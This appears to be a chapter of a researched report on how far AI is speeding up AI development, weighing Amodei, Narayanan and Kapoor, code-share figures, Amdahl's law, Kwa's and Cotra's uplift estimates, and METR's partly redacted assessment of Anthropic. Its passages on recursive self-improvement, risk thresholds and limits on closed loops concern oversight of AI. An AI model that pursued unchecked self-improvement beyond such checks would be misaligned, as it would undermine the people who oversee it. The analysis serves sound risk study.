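Even if Naam, Lambert and Thorstad are all wrong and the feedback does run away, Dario Amodei would not expect a transformed world within months. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. He then names five things that would limit how much all that intelligence could achieve.

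| Limit | Amodei's reasoning |
|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments on them take as long as they take |
| The need for data | Particle physicists have many clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Some systems are chaotic, so even a superb mind could not predict them far ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, the duty not to harm people and plain reluctance all slow a technology down |
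| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable |

Amodei said in 2024 that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). But he doesn't treat all five limits as fixed. A smart enough AI could design an experiment in a dish to replace one on live animals, or build instruments to collect the missing data. He expects other factors to limit intelligence severely at first, then less as it finds ways around them. He considers only physical laws and some of the complexity to be absolute limits.

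After weighing all this, Amodei forecast that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. This tenfold speed-up would be unprecedented, but six months of it would bring only about five years of ordinary progress. The forecast is an informed guess. Amodei trained as a biophysicist and gives his reasons, but he does not derive the factor of ten from data, and as the head of an AI company, he has an interest in making large promises.

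Amodei's later statements show that someone can believe in very fast AI and still be patient about everything else. In January, Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, restated the hopes of his earlier essay but focused on the risks, and doubted whether our social and political systems were mature enough for such power. By September he was alarmed, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer and that companies must slow down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his view that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei has since proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

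Anyone who proposes a speed limit for AI must think AI could exceed it. Yet in the September essay Amodei still wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". In 2024 he had counted the five to ten years from the arrival of very powerful AI, which he thought might come as early as 2026. His expected date for the cures has therefore barely moved, even though the pace of AI now frightens him, as one would expect if he thinks biology and institutions determine how soon the cures arrive.

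Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take much longer than months to transform the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. They argue that after a method is invented, companies must turn it into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own pace, and a better model directly speeds up only part of this process.

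In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also warn that readers who came to agree with them because the model GPT-5 was a disappointment may have misunderstood their thesis. The thesis is mainly about how societies absorb a technology, so an impressive new model does little to refute it, and benchmark scores cannot test it. Evidence would have to come from hospitals, offices and national accounts, and would arrive slowly.

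In September 2026, after Anthropic published its chart of how much research Claude was doing, Narayanan applied the argument to AI companies. He wrote that a company can hand a task to AI without automating it, automate tasks without automating the whole process, and automate the whole process without speeding up progress, let alone causing an explosion. He predicts that AI will take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people do the work in between, which is hard to specify but still essential. He would therefore expect no sudden jump even if AI did 100% of the tasks in most office jobs.

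Narayanan adds that science as a whole has been slowing down by most measures, while individual scientists have become more productive. AI may worsen this, because researchers who consult similar models tend to have similar ideas. He admits it is probably too early to tell whether this will hurt the AI companies. He also welcomes the human bottleneck because it keeps people in control, and suggests that governments regulate fully closed loops of self-improvement, where that control could break down.

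Believers in an explosion answer part of this argument well by pointing out that AI research needs no hospitals, harvests or planning permission, so AI's own abilities could explode even if the outside world changes slowly. Aschenbrenner's forecast likewise puts AI research first and other fields later. Such an AI could then work on the limits that slow other fields, as Amodei expects. This possibility weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades more than Amodei's forecast of five to ten years, which already takes it into account.

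Patel's forecast also casts doubt on whether people will always keep the work in between. He agrees that today's models are worse than humans at almost everything, and has long argued that they are less productive because they learn poorly. But he expects automated research to produce systems as generally capable as people within about a year. Such a system could learn the unwritten parts of a job as a new employee does. Narayanan's prediction depends on AI remaining unable to learn those parts. His main precedent is the software industry, where the prediction has so far been tested only with models that learn much less well on the job than people do.

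## What the share of code written by AI shows

The strong claim also starts from software. Its second step is to infer that research must be going many times faster because AI writes most of the code. That follows only if more code means more useful code, and more useful code leads to more research. The companies' own figures, a few experiments and some simple mathematics show how much smaller the gain in research is than the gain in code.

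### What the companies count

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged in May 2026 into its production codebase, the shared code its products and systems run on. In early 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have given a higher figure, 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is more cautious because the company cannot trace every line Claude wrote and because other software generated some of the remaining lines.

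OpenAI and Google report similar shares. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AI writes roughly 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). The article adds that the evidence on productivity is much more contested than one might infer from this figure. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, up from 50% in autumn 2025 and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Human developers then review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

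The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much work gets done. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 20 while AI writes the other 80, the AI share is 80%, but the total output hasn't changed. Whether this saves time depends on how long the engineer takes to instruct the AI and check its work.

A share also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. OpenAI reports that Codex, its coding agent, accounts for 99.8% of the text its models generate inside the company each week. That share can hardly rise further, however much more useful Codex becomes. By October, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, had said that the share of AI-written code was no longer relevant at Google and that the company now tracks productivity and quality instead, as Fraga (2026) reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido*.

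Anthropic's second figure is more useful because it measures output. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged, on average, eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, so 2024 was not an unusually weak baseline. But Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity without accounting for quality.

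Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but the company had been content to put them off, so they were worth less to it than four years of planned work.

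Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value. One reader objected that developers at good companies are responsible for the quality of whatever they submit, so for Redwood to be right, the standard of submitted code would have to have fallen a long way. It apparently hasn't at Anthropic, where many staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about equal by May 2026. But this answers only part of Redwood's argument, because well-written code can still do something unimportant.

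### Amdahl's law

Suppose that every new line is as valuable as the old ones. Coding is still only part of research, and the rest of the work takes as long as before. Computer scientists call the resulting limit Amdahl's law:

*speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)*

Here *p* is the share of the total time that coding used to take, and *s* is how many times faster coding has become.

A 100-hour project might include 40 hours of coding. If coding becomes ten times faster, those 40 hours shrink to four. With the other 60 hours unchanged, the project takes 64 hours, so it goes only about 1.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would still need 60 hours, so it could go at most about 1.7 times faster.

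| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That work goes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | It takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

The law allows very large speed-ups, as the bottom row shows, but only if AI speeds up nearly all of the work. Faster coding alone cannot make research many times faster unless coding was already nearly all of the work.

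Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs as much code, and as much of every other kind of work, as before. But researchers who can get code with almost no effort may well change how they work.

### The argument that eight times the code means more than twice the research

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that Anthropic's researchers must have changed how they work. He wants to know their uplift, or how many times more they get done with AI than without it. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, and every project still needed the same amount of code. Even if coding took no time, they could finish at most twice as many projects, and so write twice as much code. But they wrote eight times as much. If the extra code is useful, they must be using it in place of other work. For example, someone who once spent a day deciding which of eight ideas to test might now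 write the code to test all eight.

To estimate what this is worth, Kwa starts with a standard formula from economics, known as Cobb–Douglas:

*uplift = M^β*

*M* is how many times more code the researchers produce, and *β* is the share of their time that coding took before AI. If they produce eight times as much code and coding took half their time, the uplift is the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Each doubling of the code multiplies research output by about 1.4, and an eightfold rise is three doublings.

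This formula assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate degree. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero when neither can replace the other, as with left and right shoes, and one in the formula above. Kwa calculated what an eightfold rise in code would imply at other values.

| Elasticity of substitution | How many times faster coding must have become | Share of time researchers now spend coding | Uplift |
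|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 |

The uplift barely changes from top to bottom. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have moved their time away from coding. To produce eight times the code in less time, they would have needed an enormous speed-up in coding, which would have freed many hours for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will have moved nearly all their time into coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same eightfold rise. The uplift is stable partly by luck, because the effect of the elasticity almost cancels out when code output grows about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight.

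Kwa also considers the case where AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central estimate is about 2.5.

### Which assumptions carry Kwa's result

The uplift depends heavily on the two numbers in the formula and hardly at all on the elasticity. Kwa assumes that coding takes half of a researcher's time because that is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very unsure of it. The formula gives an uplift of 2.3 if coding takes 40% of the time, as in the 100-hour example, and exactly 2 if it takes a third.

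The eightfold rise is even more doubtful, because the formula works only if each new line is worth as much as an old one, and AI tends to use more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial of AI coding tools, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a factor in the middle of that range reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to around two. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. The newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones in use then, so most of the rise from 2.5 to eight must have another cause.

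Low-value code could be that cause. Kwa's colleagues at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa also assumes researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, but some may write more code because coding with AI is fun.

Nate Rush, who also works at METR, agrees that an uplift of two is plausible but thinks Kwa trusts one measure too much. Rush says that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the output is nearly worthless, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of only about 1.6.

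One of Kwa's assumptions, that AI helps only with code, makes his estimate too low. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa therefore makes a good case that Amdahl's law, applied to coding alone, understates how much AI helps a researcher. His case for any exact figure above two is weaker, because fairly ordinary amounts of padding and low-value code would bring the uplift below two.

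### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough

METR (2026) measured how much AI-written code maintainers would accept into their projects. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real faults in open-source programs and automatic tests check the result. Four maintainers of three of these programs reviewed 296 AI-written changes as they would in their normal work, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

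Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke other code or did not really fix the fault. A high score on this benchmark therefore overstated how much finished work a model could deliver.

The study has limits as evidence about 2026. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, and Claude's code had been improving with each generation. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would get comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

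The study also counts more against benchmark scores than against Anthropic's figures, which include only code the company has already merged. Human review is now a bottleneck, and the study would undermine those figures if Anthropic had lowered its standards to cope with the volume. Instead, the company has added a Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website.

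### What people report and what trials find

Lines of code are a poor measure, so companies also survey their staff. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

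A fourfold productivity gain would be extraordinary. On one straightforward reading, it would mean that Anthropic's AI is as valuable to the company as having each technical employee do four hours of work in every hour without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out this reading and discusses what the company meant by productivity.

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

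The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers returning from the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, but both results are uncertain enough to be compatible with no gain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a separate analysis of the same data, found a 6% speed-up overall and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most.

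METR considers these numbers too low, because the developers who expected most from AI avoided the trial. Many no longer wanted to do half their work without it, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Others ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long a single task had taken. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much. Both trials also finished before Anthropic's staff had the models they were asked about in March.

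Another method gives higher estimates, but they vary widely between people. METR (2026) used an AI judge to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would have taken a skilled engineer without AI. For seven METR staff members, the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures cover only tasks that people chose to give the agent, so they can't be applied to a whole working week.

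Much of the disagreement comes from confusing speed with value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. People use AI for things that would otherwise have taken too long to be worth doing. For example, a researcher might make an interactive display of some data in a tenth of the time, even though it adds little to the project.

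METR suspects that Anthropic's staff, too, may be basing their estimates on the tasks they now do with AI, which would make those estimates too high. If their fourfold figure shrank in the same proportion as the answers in METR's survey, it would fall to between 1.9 and 2.7. The comparison is rough, but the range includes the 2.5 that Kwa estimated from lines of code.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

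METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 to support the conclusion that the model could not automate research. METR wrote in its review that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because it had too few respondents, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but on other evidence. Bad surveys can therefore understate what AI can do as well as overstate it. The March poll fixed the small sample by asking 130 people, but they still had the difficult task of imagining their jobs without AI.

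### From a faster researcher to faster research

Research also needs compute, so even an exact figure for uplift would not show how much faster research goes. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt: when compute stays the same, the speed of research is proportional to uplift raised to the power of 0.55. The table applies this rule to the estimates above.

| Estimate | Researcher's uplift | Speed-up of research |
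|---|---|---|
| Rush's discounts for padding and low-value code | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Kwa's simplest formula | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic staff's own median estimate | 4 | 2.1 |

The exponent is an estimate, and a higher one would make every speed-up larger. But on this rule, even if Anthropic's staff had judged their own productivity correctly, the company's research in the spring of 2026 would have been going only about twice as fast as without AI. That is a remarkable effect for tools that wrote almost none of the company's code in early 2025, but far less than an eightfold rise in code suggests. It is also close to the pace METR found that autumn when it looked at how quickly the models were improving.

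## How much AI has sped up AI development so far

METR measured how quickly finished models were improving, rather than estimating the speed-up from how much more researchers get done. Its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most direct public evidence for step 2 of the strong claim, that AI research now goes much faster. The assessment supports a roughly twofold speed-up, with a wide margin of error. Readers can check much less of the case for what caused the speed-up than of the evidence for the speed-up itself.

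### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, and did the work of two or three full-time employees, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. The team saw scores for unreleased models, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it did not have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's internal systems.

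The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index developed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, giving more credit for harder tests. This allows models from 2024 and 2026 to be compared on one scale, even though the old tests are too easy for the newer models. The scores of Anthropic's models used to rise in a nearly straight line over time, so faster progress appears as a steeper line.

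METR compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

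On the main estimate, Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in a single year.

The first range, the 95% interval, allows for noise in the scores, assuming that METR analysed them correctly. The second shows how much the estimate changes with the method, and its lower end is barely an acceleration. In Anthropic's own figures from the spring, for example, progress had sped up 1.9-fold if the old trend ended with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3-fold if it ended one model later, with Opus 4.6. The second figure was higher because the new trend then rested on about two months of data.

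The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and mean that the true acceleration was less than 1.9-fold. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, which would give less reason to doubt the 1.9-fold estimate.

Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise an unchanged pace. That interpretation no longer fits when the newest internal models are included, and the estimate rises to 1.9 from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with a recent Haiku model. People outside the companies may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

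Two weeks later, METR published a separate study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded that the abilities useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's benchmarks have the same weakness. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a better model can hardly score higher, so the estimate depends on the few tests that are still difficult.

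The index also covers only tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can check, which are the tasks on which AI has improved most. METR says it is uncertain how far the scores reflect broader real-world ability, so a doubled pace on the index could come with a smaller gain in judgement or open-ended work. The earlier period might also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

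### AI's share of the speed-up

A laboratory's models can improve faster for reasons other than AI doing research, such as many more training chips, better staff or luck. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in late 2025. It thinks other factors probably played a part, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. The AI Futures Project's forecasters used that figure when they moved their dates forward. METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain.

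METR reports that AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers at the company described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions might come soon. Humans and AI together produced the acceleration, which fits the loose meaning of recursive self-improvement but not Anthropic's stricter one.

METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding matters most for the strong claim, but it is one of the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

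Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and describe roughly what they covered. They included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts. Readers can therefore examine the slope of the index, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgement on the 80% and the missing bottlenecks.

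METR's assessment is more trustworthy because METR took no money, stated how wrong it could be, and openly criticised the redactions, even though it acknowledged that companies might deny it access in future for doing so. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed their work. The secret evidence may be less decisive than readers who can't see it would assume. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together.

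Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. More evaluators would reduce dependence on one group's judgement, but other outsiders could not check the figures for themselves if the company still removed the evidence before publication.

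### What Anthropic said in August

On August 14, Anthropic published a risk report on its models from February to July. Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The private version, which METR was allowed to read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration in progress from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed the public better than "less than two".

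METR's interval is far too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The difference matters because Anthropic uses two as a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. According to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, there are two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress". Overall progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, or Anthropic must expect it to be. AI's automation of research, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

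The policy compares the pace of progress with the past, whereas the public statement in August compared it with a world without AI. If progress would have slowed without AI, for example because the easy ideas had run out, AI could be making research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, even if models are improving less than twice as fast as before.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra also believes the acceleration threshold has been crossed. Anthropic wrote in its public share offering filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

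In May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's February argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. Anthropic's August report addressed this objection by estimating the speed-up, which the company had good reason to do because its other evidence was becoming less useful. A security writer's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company kept this risk at "low" with noticeably less conviction because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Such tests can show that a model is not yet good enough to automate research, but they give no further reassurance once models pass them all.

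Few people had expected so large an effect by the end of the year. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. By late September, Anthropic estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. These estimates were based on different evidence from METR's and also kept rising, which is a reason not to dismiss METR's figure just because its central value sounds too high.

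### How productive the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works this out in three stages.

Models improve partly through more training compute and partly through software progress, which gets more ability from the same compute. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so software must account for all of the acceleration. Suppose each had contributed half a unit of progress per year. For the total to double to two units while compute still supplies half a unit, software must supply one and a half, three times as much as before. If software had supplied two-thirds of the progress, it would have to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

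Cotra then assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so the researchers' uplift has to be the square of the software speed-up. That gives an uplift of between four and nine.

Finally, a lab that moves faster also uses up its easy ideas faster. Cotra therefore raises her guess to about ten, and stresses how uncertain it is. She means that each researcher gets through ten days' work a day, not that each has nine assistants, who would get in one another's way.

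Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x from the company's internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own estimate. The agreement is less convincing because such reports have a poor record. In March the median answer was 4x, and METR had good reasons to think even that was too high. Kwa estimated about 2.5x from the amount of code. Models have improved since the spring, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference between 2.5x and 12x.

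### Tadepalli's case for giving chips more credit

A much smaller uplift from AI could explain the same acceleration if Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic very probably did, and that AI therefore accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, the chips that produce the finished models. Tadepalli is concerned with *research* compute, which runs the experiments. He uses Greenblatt's formula:

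*software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

Suppose AI makes the researchers *K* times as productive. They now have *K* times as many ideas ready to test, so an extra chip is worth more to the company than before. In this formula, the value of an extra chip depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If chips still cost the same, the company should keep adding them until that ratio returns to its old level, which happens when research compute has also grown *K*-fold. Progress then speeds up by

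*K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K*

To double the pace of research, AI then needs to make researchers only twice as productive if they also get twice the compute. Without the extra compute, it would have to make them about 3.5 times as productive. In the first case, the productivity gain speeds up research by a factor of about 1.46 and the extra compute by about 1.37, for a combined factor of two. Because the factors multiply, Tadepalli divides the credit according to the exponents, 55% to AI and 45% to compute.

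METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, Tadepalli divides that 80% between AI (44% of the total) and research compute (36%), and the other 20% remains unexplained.

He infers his conclusion from what a sensible company would do. He has remarks by Anthropic's staff, but no figures for its research compute. One staff member said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another said they were no longer short of code, only of ideas and compute. Researchers need more chips to test ten ideas than to test one.

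Other figures make the inference plausible. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. But this includes the chips that serve customers, and the spending had been growing fast for years. Research compute would explain an acceleration only if it had risen above its old trend. Anthropic could probably afford that, since, as Todd noted in the spring, more revenue means more money for compute. He calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

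The weakest assumption is that extra chips cost no more than earlier ones. Anthropic has to buy them in a tight market or take them away from training and customers. Tadepalli calculates that AI would deserve 80% of the credit if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of research compute. In that case, the company would have added less than a third of the chips that his simple version predicts. He also considers whether Anthropic was slow to reallocate its chips, but finds it hard to believe that a company so focused on this would have left so much undone after a year.

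His answer also depends on the exponents. If labour mattered far more than compute, AI's share of the credit would be larger. But Tadepalli points out that, by Epoch AI's estimates, companies spend more on research compute than on staff. If they spend on each roughly in line with what it contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.55, and AI's share would be even smaller.

METR and Tadepalli may disagree partly because they count AI's contribution differently. Without AI, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra chips, so METR could reasonably have attributed their effect to AI. But Tadepalli's division is more useful for judging the strong claim, because self-sustaining acceleration cannot rely on a growing supply of chips. A company can double the pace once by doubling both its researchers' productivity and their compute, but to repeat this it must double the compute again.

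The same argument changes how to read METR's finding that there would be no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli accepts this finding because Anthropic can give its researchers more compute. If he is right, compute is not a bottleneck partly because Anthropic keeps paying for more of it, and governments could slow the acceleration by capping research compute, as the AI Futures Project has proposed.

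His argument also makes the 12-fold uplift less necessary. If research compute grew in step with uplift, Cotra's two- to threefold speed-up in software would require only a two- to threefold uplift, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. That is close to Kwa's estimate from lines of code, though his data came from the spring. Quarterly figures for research compute since 2024 would do much to settle the matter. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies report how they allocate their compute, but METR's assessment did not include these figures. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and making its models more capable.

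### Why a 52-fold gain on a test did not mean 52-fold progress

Gains on a single task can be much larger than gains in overall progress. Anthropic tests how much Claude can speed up a small training program, and the speedup rose from threefold to 52-fold in the eleven months to April 2026, a 17-fold improvement. METR estimates that the pace of the company's overall progress doubled over roughly the same period.

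The test covers only the part of research that suits AI best. The task specifies what to improve, and Claude gets a score within minutes and can try again any number of times. The small training program also contains inefficiencies that Anthropic's engineers would have removed from their own programs long ago. In a real project, someone has to identify work worth doing, find the chips to test it and check that a gain in a small model also appears in a large one.

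The result is still good evidence of how quickly AI is acquiring the skills that research needs, but not of how fast research as a whole is moving, for the same reason that a tenfold speed-up in coding made the 100-hour project only 1.6 times faster. The index measures the finished model, so it includes every delay along the way, but it does not show what caused a change. To attribute the acceleration to AI, METR had to combine the index with interviews and internal records, and most of the redactions were in that part of the analysis.

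### What one doubling says about the next

If AI doubles the pace of progress, that pace may not double again or even last. Suppose AI made every researcher ten times as productive and then stopped improving. The laboratory would progress much faster for a while, but it would also reach the harder ideas sooner. As Cotra explains, growth in staff and compute used to offset this increasing difficulty at the old pace. At the new pace, AI's boost to productivity would have to keep growing just to hold progress steady. If the boost stayed at tenfold, progress would gradually slow towards its old rate.

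Speeding up software progress further would require even larger gains in researchers' productivity. The table uses Greenblatt's formula to show how much more productive researchers would have to be than they are without AI for software progress to reach a given pace. Every figure would be higher if the formula accounted for new ideas getting harder to find.

| Pace of software progress | Uplift needed with no extra research compute | Uplift needed if research compute grows in step |
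|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old rate | 3.5 | 2, with 2 times the compute |
| 4 times | 12 | 4, with 4 times the compute |
| 8 times | 44 | 8, with 8 times the compute |
| 20 times | 232 | 20, with 20 times the compute |

Without extra chips, researchers must become another 3.5 times as productive each time the pace doubles. With extra chips, their productivity only has to double, but the company must also double its research compute each time, on top of the growth it had already planned. The bottom row shows the pace needed to fit ten years of progress into six months. No company could multiply its research compute 20-fold in that time, so AI would have to make researchers much closer to 232 times as productive than to 20 times.

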